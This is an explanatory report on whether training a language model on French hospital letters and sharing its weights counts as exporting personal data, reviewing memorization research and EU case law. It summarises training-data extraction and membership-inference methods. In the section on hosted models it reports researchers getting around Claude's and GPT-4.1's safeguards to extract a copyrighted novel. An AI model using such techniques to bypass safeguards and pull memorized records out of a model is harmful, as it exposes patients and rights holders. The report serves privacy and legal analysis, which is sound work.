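# Does Training an AI Model on Data Count as Moving That Data Across Borders?

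## What can cross a border when a model is trained

Many countries restrict sending certain data abroad. European Union law limits where companies may send personal data, and the United States limits who may obtain sensitive data about Americans. Anyone who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model on restricted data can send the model to another country, or let people there use it, while the data stays in the original country. Regulators and courts then have to decide whether the data has also crossed the border. They disagree, partly about how much of its training data a model retains and partly because the laws they apply regulate different things.

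### How training turns text into numbers

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Programmers write the function's general structure as computer code, which they often publish. The model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts.

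The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) contains an example of a model with only two parameters. A company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget and starts with a poor guess that sales equal 2 times advertising plus 5,000. It compares the predictions with its past sales, adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, and arrives at, say, 50 times advertising plus 7,500. The formula is shaped by the sales records but doesn't list them, and how much of the records it still holds depends on how many there were. With fifty years of records, the two numbers express a trend, and nobody could work back from them to any single year. With only two years of records, the line runs exactly through both, and anyone who enters one of the two advertising figures gets the true sales for that year.

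Training a language model follows the same steps on a far larger scale. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The software runs the model on a batch of text and checks the probability the model gave to each token that came next. It then computes a gradient update, a small change to the weights that would have made those tokens more likely, applies it, and moves to the next batch.

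Suppose a hospital letter reads "the patient was admitted with chest pain". Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "pain" after "chest". If the letter also gives the patient's name and street, the same calculation makes the model slightly more likely to predict that street after that name. The procedure does not separate medical French, which the hospital wants the model to learn, from a fact about one woman in Nantes. The U.S. Copyright Office says more generally that the aim may be to learn abstract patterns, but the process does not seem confined to any particular level of abstraction.

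Hospital models may also be trained on the same text many times. In *DrBERT*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2023) trained language models on 1.7 million de-identified reports from Nantes University Hospital, about 655 million words. (Their models fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but training adjusts the weights in the same way.) Training ran for 80,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each. Even at two tokens per word, that is more than a hundred passes through the reports.

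Once training ends, the model no longer needs the text. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, but no one can open that file and look up a patient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says language models store what they learn in parameter values rather than in a traditional database, which makes it hard or impossible to correct or delete a particular item.

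A hospital cannot rely on the argument that a model file is too small to contain its training data. The argument has some force for a general-purpose model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, and the smallest version has 8 billion parameters, so it saw nearly 1,900 tokens for every parameter. But the Nantes reports take up only about 4 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them would be four times the size of the text, with about twelve parameters for each word. These ratios do not measure memorization (the retention of specific training examples in the parameters), which also depends on duplicates and on how unusual a passage is.

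### Data, computers, weights and users

The data, the computers that do the training, the weights, and the people who use the finished model all matter for the border question, and each can be in a different country.

Hospital data usually sits in a data warehouse with restricted access. *Learning structures of the French clinical language* (Dura, Jean and colleagues, 2022) used the warehouse of the Greater Paris University Hospitals, which holds 80 million text reports and covers 11 million patients. Outside researchers need a review board's approval and a signed contract before they see any of it. The team trained its model from scratch in 25 days on eight graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, but that model was small, with a little over 100 million parameters. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* trained models of 5 and 20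 billion parameters, which took about 6 and 20 days on 560 processors, each more powerful than those used in Paris. Few hospitals own hardware like this, so they have a practical reason to send data to someone who does.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and people use the model over a network. The choice between the two also determines where users' own data goes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisation running the open weights of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its own servers keeps its prompts there and sends nothing to China. Any training data left in a model would travel the other way, from provider to user, inside the weights or in the model's answers.

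Some hospitals avoid exporting patient data by bringing the model's weights to it. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, which cannot send patient information outside, runs a very large open-weight model on a single machine within its closed network. In France, Tripodi and Meoni train a small model on synthetic reports and then refine it inside the hospital, so that no confidential data leaves. The export problem returns if a hospital later wants to share a model that it has trained on patient records.

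### A French hospital group and five cases

A French hospital group might train an 8-billion-parameter model on its patient letters, such as discharge summaries and referrals. Whether it starts from random weights or an existing open-weight model, training on the letters changes the weights. The scale is realistic, since *A large language model for electronic health records* presents GatorTron, an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained partly on de-identified notes from University of Florida Health. The Health Data Hub, France's public health-data body, lists the Paris hospitals, the private chains Elsan and Ramsay Santé, and the AI company Mistral among the partners in its medical AI project PARTAGES.

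The group has American partners. It could involve them in five ways.

| Case | Patient letters | Weights | What leaves France |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to a US data centre for training | take shape in the US | the letters |
| B | stay in France | go to the US after training in France | the weights |
| C | stay in France | stay in France; US staff have hosted access | the model's answers |
| D | stay in France | go online for anyone to download | the weights, to any country |
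| E | stay in France | change as partners combine their training | gradient updates only |

In Case A, the data moves to the United States, even if the data centre deletes the letters on the day training ends and no employee ever reads one. Removing the names first does not change this. Tannier, Abbara and colleagues (2026), in *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French*, note that such text is pseudonymised, not anonymous, because there is no guarantee that the patients cannot be re-identified. Nobody needs to examine the model to know that a transfer took place, though the transfer may well be lawful, because European law allows transfers under certain conditions.

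The dispute concerns cases B to E, in which no letter leaves France. In case B the American partner receives a complete copy of the weights and can study them, query the model without limit or train it further. In case C the partner receives no file, and the hospital can filter answers, log them or cut off access. In case D the group does not choose who receives the weights and cannot take them back once people have copied them. In case E the training is split, and the hospital computes gradient updates from its letters and sends those abroad instead.

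French researchers already treat models trained on clinical reports with caution. Tannier and colleagues warn that such models can memorize patient information, which makes sharing them legally and ethically difficult. To avoid this problem, they recruited 104 medical residents to write more than 7,000 reports about invented patients. Labrak and colleagues trained some of their models on public web pages and others on the Nantes reports, and announced an open-source release for the models trained on web pages.

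### Three premises

The claim that data crosses the border in cases B to E rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Training leaves data in the weights.
2. What is left there is data of a regulated kind.
3. Moving the model, or opening it to users abroad, is a regulated act.

If all three premises hold, the hospital group has sent regulated data abroad. People who reject this conclusion do not all deny the same premise. In case E, the first premise has to be about the gradient updates, because those are what the group sends.

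The first premise is a matter of fact, and the parties disagree about it less than their statements suggest. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. Publishers replied with examples of models reproducing their texts word for word. OpenAI concedes that this happens on rare occasions and regards it as a bug. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), most large language models memorize at least some of their training text verbatim or nearly so, even if the share is very small. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a given model retains and whether anyone can extract it, and researchers can test both.

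Whether the second premise holds depends on what the model retains. A model that can recite a drug leaflet has memorized text that isn't about any patient. Data protection law applies only if the retained material is personal data, which in the EU means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered the point at Ireland's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It declined to say that every model trained on personal data contains some, and left regulators to decide case by case.

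De-identification makes the hospital's position harder to judge. The Paris team replaced names and other direct identifiers with fake ones before training. If its model repeated a passage, the output could be a real medical history under a false name. That history would be personal data only if someone could still work out whose it is, which is unlikely for a common fracture but plausible for a very rare disease in a small town.

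The third premise is about conduct. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, starts from the observation that data protection duties fall on people and activities, not on objects. Training a model, storing it, offering it as a service and typing in prompts must therefore be assessed separately, and the results may differ. The hospital group might be sending personal data in case B, where it gives a copy to a known recipient, but not in case C, if its American staff only ask for help with phrasing and no patient appears in the answers. For data protection, the question is whether the group has made a transfer, which means disclosing personal data to a recipient in another country or making it available to them.

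### Four bodies of law

Data protection law, which in the EU is chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts transfers of personal data, so the argument under that law depends on all three premises.

US rules on sensitive data, especially one from the Justice Department, limit how people and companies tied to countries such as China or Russia can access large collections of data about Americans. Testing these rules requires reversing the example, so that an American hospital group has a Chinese partner.

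Export control law restricts sending listed goods, software and technology abroad, mainly for national security reasons. A government can list the model weights themselves, as the US did in a January 2025 interim rule for certain advanced models whose developers have not published the weights. Such a rule applies whether or not the model has memorized anything, and whether its training data was secret or public.

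Copyright law restricts the copying of protected works and, in some countries, the import of unlawful copies. An English court has ruled on a version of case D, with photographs in place of patient letters. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion, which the company had probably trained in the United States and then offered for download in the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the judge found that offering the weights and the downloads that followed amounted to importation, so Getty won on the third premise. It lost on the first because the judge also found that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one, as the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes from the 2025 judgment.

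## What training leaves in a model's weights

Suppose the French hospital group trains its model on a letter saying that Mme Durand, 54, of 12 rue des Lilas, came in on 3 March with an ectopic pregnancy. The finished model might complete that sentence word for word (verbatim memorization), complete it with only the date wrong (approximate memorization), or give her diagnosis in words that appear in no letter (factual memorization). All three expose the patient, but a search for exact copies would find only the first.

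Near-copies are also much more common than exact ones. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. Google found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized.

### How researchers test for memorization

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They call this discoverable extraction. Because they already have the passage, a success shows that the model retained it but not that an outsider could have obtained it.

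Extractable memorization is memorized text that someone could get out of the model in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable only if there is evidence that the model memorized it and the passage is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

Anyone who holds the weights can also calculate the probability that the model will produce a given passage, without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90 percent chance, the whole passage has a chance of 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. That is very high for a passage this long, because probabilities shrink quickly with length, and it usually means that the model has memorized the passage.

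Membership inference tests whether a complete record, already in hand, was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model predicts the record unusually well. It recovers no text, but membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who learned that a patient's letter was in the training data would know that the patient had gone to the hospital about HIV.

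| Test | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable extraction | The model can complete the passage, from memory or by prediction | A longer or different opening might bring the passage out |
| Extraction without the document | An outsider can obtain the text | The weights may still hold it |
| Probability of a passage | The weights hold the passage, if the probability is well above that of similar unseen text | The weights may hold it in a form this opening does not bring out |
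| Membership inference | The record was probably in the training data | The record may have left only a faint trace |

Failing to extract training data from a model does not prove that its weights contain none. The dispute over what a successful extraction proves is partly about words. The Gemma 3 report describes memorization but adds that it does not imply a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that if a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage, the information must be in its parameters, because there is nowhere else for it to be. The two statements are compatible. Nobody can open the weights file and read Mme Durand's letter, but the numbers in the file may be enough to reconstruct it. That is enough for the first premise,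 that training leaves data in the weights.

### The first extraction experiments

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training text, including personal information. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini and others, found that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage when the model is larger, when the passage occurs more often in the training data, and when the tester supplies a longer opening.

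*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measured the effect of model size by testing the Pythia family of open models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Given the text that came before each one, the model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6 percent of them exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7 percent.

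Repetition matters even more. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of two models on 1,000 training passages. The models reproduced a passage's continuation in about 1 percent of attempts when the passage occurred once in the training data, and in 45 to 49 percent when it occurred ten times or more. Only 26 passages occurred that often, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

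The best figures on how the length of the opening affects what a model repeats come from a model the same size as the hospital group's. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. When they supplied the first 50 tokens of a record, 2.3 percent of the model's answers repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it. With 500 tokens, 28 percent did. Before this training, the same model scored 7 percent with the 500-token opening, although it had never seen the records. Some of the apparent memorization must therefore be standard medical phrasing that any capable model can predict.

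In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extended this work from research models to a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. They counted an output as training data only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was a little over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The standard test of giving a model the opening of a document would have missed most of these matches, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations and chatbots rarely continue a document.

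### How much 8 billion parameters can hold

Extraction finds particular passages but does not measure how much a model could hold in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate that total.

They treat memorization as a form of compression. The better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits it takes to store the passage using the model. A passage to which the model gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose storing Mme Durand's letter takes 400 bits with a reference model that knows medical French but never saw the letter, and 100 bits with the hospital's model. The hospital's model has then memorized 300 bits of the letter. Comparing it with the reference model excludes whatever could be predicted from a good knowledge of medical French.

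To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. A random string has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. The researchers drew each token from 2,048 options, so they knew that each one carried exactly 11 bits of information. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

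For the hospital group's model, the calculation is:

- 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits
- 28.8 billion bits ÷ 8 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 gigabytes

That capacity is tiny compared with the training set of a general-purpose model. The smallest Llama 3.1, a model of the same size, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of plain text, although Morris and colleagues put it at only 7. Even on the lower figure, the training set is nearly 2,000 times as large as the model's capacity. Compressing the text would narrow the gap somewhat, but such a model cannot have kept more than a small fraction of its training data.

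A hospital's data is much smaller. A line with a patient's name, date of birth, address and diagnosis takes about 100 characters, or 800 bits. At that size, 28.8 billion bits would hold 36 million lines. The Nantes hospital reports total about 4 gigabytes. Nearly all of them would fit uncompressed, and ordinary compression software shrinks text to around a third of its size. The hospital group therefore cannot infer from limited capacity that its model did not retain most of the letters.

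The figure of 3.6 gigabytes depends on several assumptions. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of up to 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. They also used random data and trained for a million steps to fill the models. A model trained on real letters uses much of its capacity for language and medicine, and its developers may stop training it long before it is full.

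Other tests have given lower figures than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar test on another family of models. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits using invented facts instead of random strings. But even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 8 million of the hospital's 100-character lines.

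The ratio of data to parameters also affects membership inference. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 19 million short passages, which is less than one token per parameter. Their membership test scored 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With nine times as many passages, the score fell to 0.55. They concluded that this kind of test cannot work on the average passage in today's large models, which are trained on 100 tokens or more per parameter. A hospital cannot rely on that conclusion, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Nantes reports would have only about 0.16 distinct training tokens per parameter, well inside the range where the test worked.

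### Whole books in the weights

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize but does not determine which passages it keeps. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues investigated this using 14 open-weight models and 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated at every step the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

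Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers used it to generate an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the book's first few words. The model had memorized less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta, and only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the collection that contained these books.

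A developer who reports a low average rate of memorization has therefore shown little about any particular document. In a hospital, a long-term patient's file is probably the text most like a famous novel in how often its passages are repeated, because doctors copy the same paragraphs from one visit's notes into the next.

A model's weights can also contain text that nobody could realistically extract. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues tested the same 70-billion-parameter model on *The Da Vinci Code*. They compared the novel with a newer book by the same author, which the model cannot have seen because it came out after training. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent of the novel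 would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages were so improbable that producing them would take longer than the age of the universe.

The difference matters for the hospital group's American partner. In case B the partner has the weights and can calculate probabilities directly, so it could detect even these faint traces, but only if it already has the text it is testing. Mme Durand's letter could therefore be in the weights in a form that only someone with a copy could use to confirm its wording.

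Companies that sell access to hosted models usually add safeguards against reproducing training text. Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards in four commercial models that were current in mid-2025, using the same Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the novel recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

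The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of Gemini or Grok. They counted only matching passages of at least 100 words, which makes coincidence very unlikely. Most of their attempts to extract other books recovered 10 percent or less, and an attempt on a novel published after the models' training failed completely.

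GPT-4.1's low figure mostly reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the model may still have memorized the rest, and further attempts extracted passages from elsewhere in the books they tested.

### Remembering and guessing

A model may produce a true statement without having memorized it. Someone who has never met Jean Martin could guess that his email address is jean.martin@gmail.com, and so could a model. Researchers can test for such guessing by running the same experiment on text that the model cannot have seen.

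Some apparent extractions fail this test. In one published method, researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treat success as a sign that the model memorized the sentence. The method works on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues found that it worked equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made years after the model's training ended. The method therefore cannot show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, although the model may well have done so.

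The same team measured how often short matches occur without memorization. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and 5,000 from articles dated after the training ended. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model was right for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just good prediction. When they asked for 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single success on unseen text was a passage that the model had probably seen. An exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorization only when it is long.

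Many personal details are only a few words long. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages on models trained on web pages. The largest model completed about 1 percent of the email addresses. In most of those cases, the preceding text revealed nearly all of the address, for instance by naming its owner. When cases with strong hints were excluded, recoveries fell to almost zero. When the researchers supplied only a person's name, about four in five of the addresses the model got right were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in the usual way. Eight methods of membership inference did little better than chance.

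Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated the risk. They are right about the hints, and the 13.6 percent that Subramani and colleagues found in Pythia may include some guesses of this kind. But the filter Luo and colleagues used also discards memorized addresses that happened to be easy to guess. Other training data also gives different results. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data included emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Across 5,000 prompts that named nobody, it produced on average 374 different email addresses that appear in those emails. The prompts held no hints, and although a common surname at a known company might match by luck, that is unlikely to explain hundreds of addresses.

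### Patient records

The experiment closest to the hospital group's plan used American family doctors' notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing 9-billion-parameter model on 378,000 notes about 27,000 patients, leaving the names in and going through the notes three times. They then prompted the model to write notes about particular patients, varying how much information they gave it.

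When researchers prompted the model with only facts about a patient that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, about 5 percent of the generated text matched the patient's real notes. When they gave the details found on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and place), 96 percent of the generated notes contained at least one stretch of 30 tokens from the patient's file. On average, these notes drew on nearly three separate visits, although the prompt mentioned only one.

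Exact matches overstate the harm, because doctors use templates. More than a third of the matching text was boilerplate, such as a standard list of symptoms that the patient did not have. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore also checked whether the output revealed sensitive diagnoses. To test whether the model could be guessing, they compared patients with each diagnosis whose notes were in the training data with patients whose notes were not, matched by age, sex and number of notes.

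The researchers scored the model on how well its output separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV among patients in the training data. Among patients it had never seen, it scored about 0.62 for abortion and about 0.50 for HIV, the latter close to guessing. So the model had learned these diagnoses from the patients' own records. With only the acquaintance's facts, it did no better on patients in the training data than on the others.

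This result answers the sceptic's objection, and it concerns factual memorization, which a search for copied text would miss. It also shows the risk depends on what the person asking already knows. A relative who had seen an appointment reminder could have learned about an abortion from this model, though a stranger would have learned almost nothing.

The rates may not apply to the French group. Ronaghi and colleagues chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, kept their names in the data, and tested the model without the later training that teaches a chatbot what to refuse. Removing names would probably lower these rates. Models that only fill in hidden words, like the ones trained on the Nantes reports, may also leak less. Ronaghi and colleagues mention that in 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues tried to recover names and illnesses from such a model with simple methods and found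 nothing meaningful.

Li and colleagues' experiment with the Yale records supports the same conclusion as the family doctors' notes. In 10,000 answers, their model reproduced 3,192 items that count as identifying health information. Most of these (2,212) were dates or ages, which are less alarming than the 901 names and 79 places. The researchers also read 200 answers by hand and found 98 sensitive details, including addictions and family circumstances, that fall outside the standard definition of identifying health information.

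### Removing data and blocking output

A developer can reduce what goes into the weights or restrict what comes out of the model. Only the first approach reduces the patient data that the hospital group sends in cases B and D, where it gives the weights away.

The simplest way to reduce memorization is to remove duplicates, because repetition increases it so much. When Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, the extraction rate for training passages fell as the dataset grew, until it matched the rate for passages outside the training data. Medical files are harder to clean, because deleting identical documents does not remove a paragraph that a doctor has pasted into a dozen different notes. More than a third of the revealing, patient-specific passages that Ronaghi and colleagues' model reproduced occurred in several notes about the same patient.

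Filtering removes sensitive details before training so that the model cannot memorize them, but filters miss some. In the 200 answers they read, Li and colleagues found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. A filter that looks only for names and dates will also leave in a sentence about a patient's addiction.

Training for less time also reduces memorization. In the Yale experiment, memorization had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that stopped early enough to avoid most of the memorization would therefore have a less accurate model.

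Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. For any set S of possible models, training must satisfy

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so nobody who studies the model can tell with confidence whether the record was in the training data. To achieve this, the training software limits each record's influence on every gradient update and then adds random noise.

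The guarantee covers only one record, but a patient may have many. If each note counts as a separate record and ε is 1, the factor for a single note is about 2.7. For a patient with ten notes, it rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A hospital would need to treat each patient's whole file as one record, which requires more noise.

Google has shown that differential privacy can work for a complete language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents what was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google's tests detected no memorization in it, but it performed worse than models trained without differential privacy. This is partly because the method protects every sentence equally. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) points out that most of an email is not confidential, so the method reduces accuracy by protecting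 text that doesn't need protection.

Developers can also leave the memorized text in the weights and block the output. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A filter that looks only for exact copies will miss near-copies, which are more common. The 2022 paper *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes this problem.

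Blocking can still help in case C, where every answer passes through the hospital's computers before American staff see it. In cases B and D, the filter stays on the hospital's computers because it is software separate from the weights.

Refusals move with the weights because training puts them there, but they are not permanent. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that further training can bring out memorized text that a model would otherwise withhold. Nor does further training reliably erase such text. When Li and colleagues tested a medical model before and after extra training on new tasks, up to 87 percent of the passages it had memorized were the same both times. A hospital that plans to hand over its weights should therefore test the model with its filters off and should not count a refusal as passing the test.

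## The view that weights hold no personal data

An experiment can show that someone could recover Mme Durand's letter from a model's weights, but whether that makes the weights personal data is a legal question. Some regulators have said it does not. Hamburg's data protection authority took the strongest position in July 2024, when it argued that language models store no personal data. If that is right, the hospital group can send its weights to the United States (case B) or put them online (case D) without transferring anyone's personal data, no matter what researchers can extract from them.

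### When information counts as personal data in the EU

Under Article 4(1) of the EU's GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to someone and it is possible to work out who that person is. A name is not essential, since an identification number, location data or details of a person's physical, genetic or social identity may be enough.

Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is "identifiable" depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, either by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by someone else. Objective factors, such as cost, time and the available technology, determine which means are reasonably likely to be used. Information that nobody could link to a person by such means is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

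In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied an earlier version of this test to a holder who had only part of the information needed to identify a person. Breyer sued to stop German federal websites from logging visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. His address could change each time he connected, and only his internet provider could link it to his name.

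The Court held that the information needed to identify someone does not all have to be held by one party. But a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. German law did not let the internet provider give Breyer's name directly to the government, which ran the websites. After a cyberattack, however, the government could ask the competent authority to obtain it. The Court thought this enough to make the IP address personal data for the government, provided the German court confirmed that the legal route existed.

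In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the reverse situation in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The sender could identify people, and the recipient perhaps could not. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names.

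The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that the comments were personal data for everyone because the key existed somewhere. It held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte, as long as Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could do either, and sent the case back to the lower court. It was interpreting the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

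The same data can therefore be personal for one holder and not for another. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, calls this the "relative" approach. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key is in the SRB's position. Its American partner might be in Deloitte's position, although a long medical history contains much more to cross-check than a comment about a bank.

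Under the relative approach, the sender must also consider who will receive the data. The Court said that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes it available to people who have reasonable means of identifying the individual. It is then personal data for those people and, indirectly, for the controller. In case B, the hospital group would have to consider whether its American partner could identify anyone. In case D, it would have to consider the same question for everyone who might download the weights, including a relative of Mme Durand who has seen her appointment reminder.

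### Hamburg's three conclusions

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, reached three conclusions:

1. Storing a language model is not processing of personal data, because the model contains none.
2. People cannot demand access to their data in the model itself, or its correction or deletion. They can make those demands about what users type in and what the system answers.
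3. Training on personal data must comply with data protection law, but if the developer broke the law, others may still lawfully use the model.

The paper separates a model from the AI system around it, which may include filters, a database and a web search. The distinction is useful because when a chatbot looks up someone's address online, its answer is not evidence of what its weights contain. The distinction also means that case C stays partly regulated even on Hamburg's view. If American staff receive an answer containing a patient's data, that answer is personal data wherever it came from.

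The Commissioner offered the paper as a contribution to debate. It does not discuss transfers abroad. The Hungarian data protection blogger poklaszlo (2024), in *Do large language models store personal data?*, thought it probably the most detailed and best-argued document any data protection authority had published on the subject. VISCHER quotes David Vasella, who found its reasoning "result-orientated" and wondered whether the authority feared an effective ban on language models.

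### Names in fragments

The Commissioner starts with how a model handles text. Software splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these tokens is about a person. "Mü" can also begin *Mühe* (effort), and "gel" can begin *gelb* (yellow). According to the paper, the name Mia Müller is not stored anywhere in the model.

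That is true of the tokens, but the same argument would imply that a patient's paper file holds no personal data, because no single letter in it is about the patient. VISCHER compares a model to a scanned CV saved as a JPEG image. The file contains information about the person's career, even though it consists only of numbers describing pixels and nobody can read it without software that turns them back into a picture.

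The paper also describes only part of a model. It treats the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, as the place where the model stores what it has learned. VISCHER points out that a model also stores information in the layers that process those lists, including the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to each other. The rest of the weights might therefore hold information about Mia Müller even if the embeddings did not.

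### Patterns of language and facts about people

A more serious argument concerns the words "relating to" in Article 4(1). The Commissioner reviews what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data: IP addresses, exam answers, official memos about residence permits, vehicle identification numbers, and the codes that record a web user's advertising preferences. The Commissioner argues that all of these point to a particular person or to something belonging to that person, whereas the link between "Mü" and "ller" records only that the two fragments often occur together in German.

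If this view is right, the weights do not relate to anyone, so the tests in *Breyer* and the SRB case would never apply. It would not matter how easily someone could identify the people in the training data.

The argument is right about most people who appear in the training data of a general-purpose model. VISCHER agrees that such a model loses most of the details in its training data, but some facts remain. OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably gave Donald Trump's date of birth as 14 June 1946, even when the wording of the question and the randomness setting changed. VISCHER concludes that the date must be in the model, since it was not in the question.

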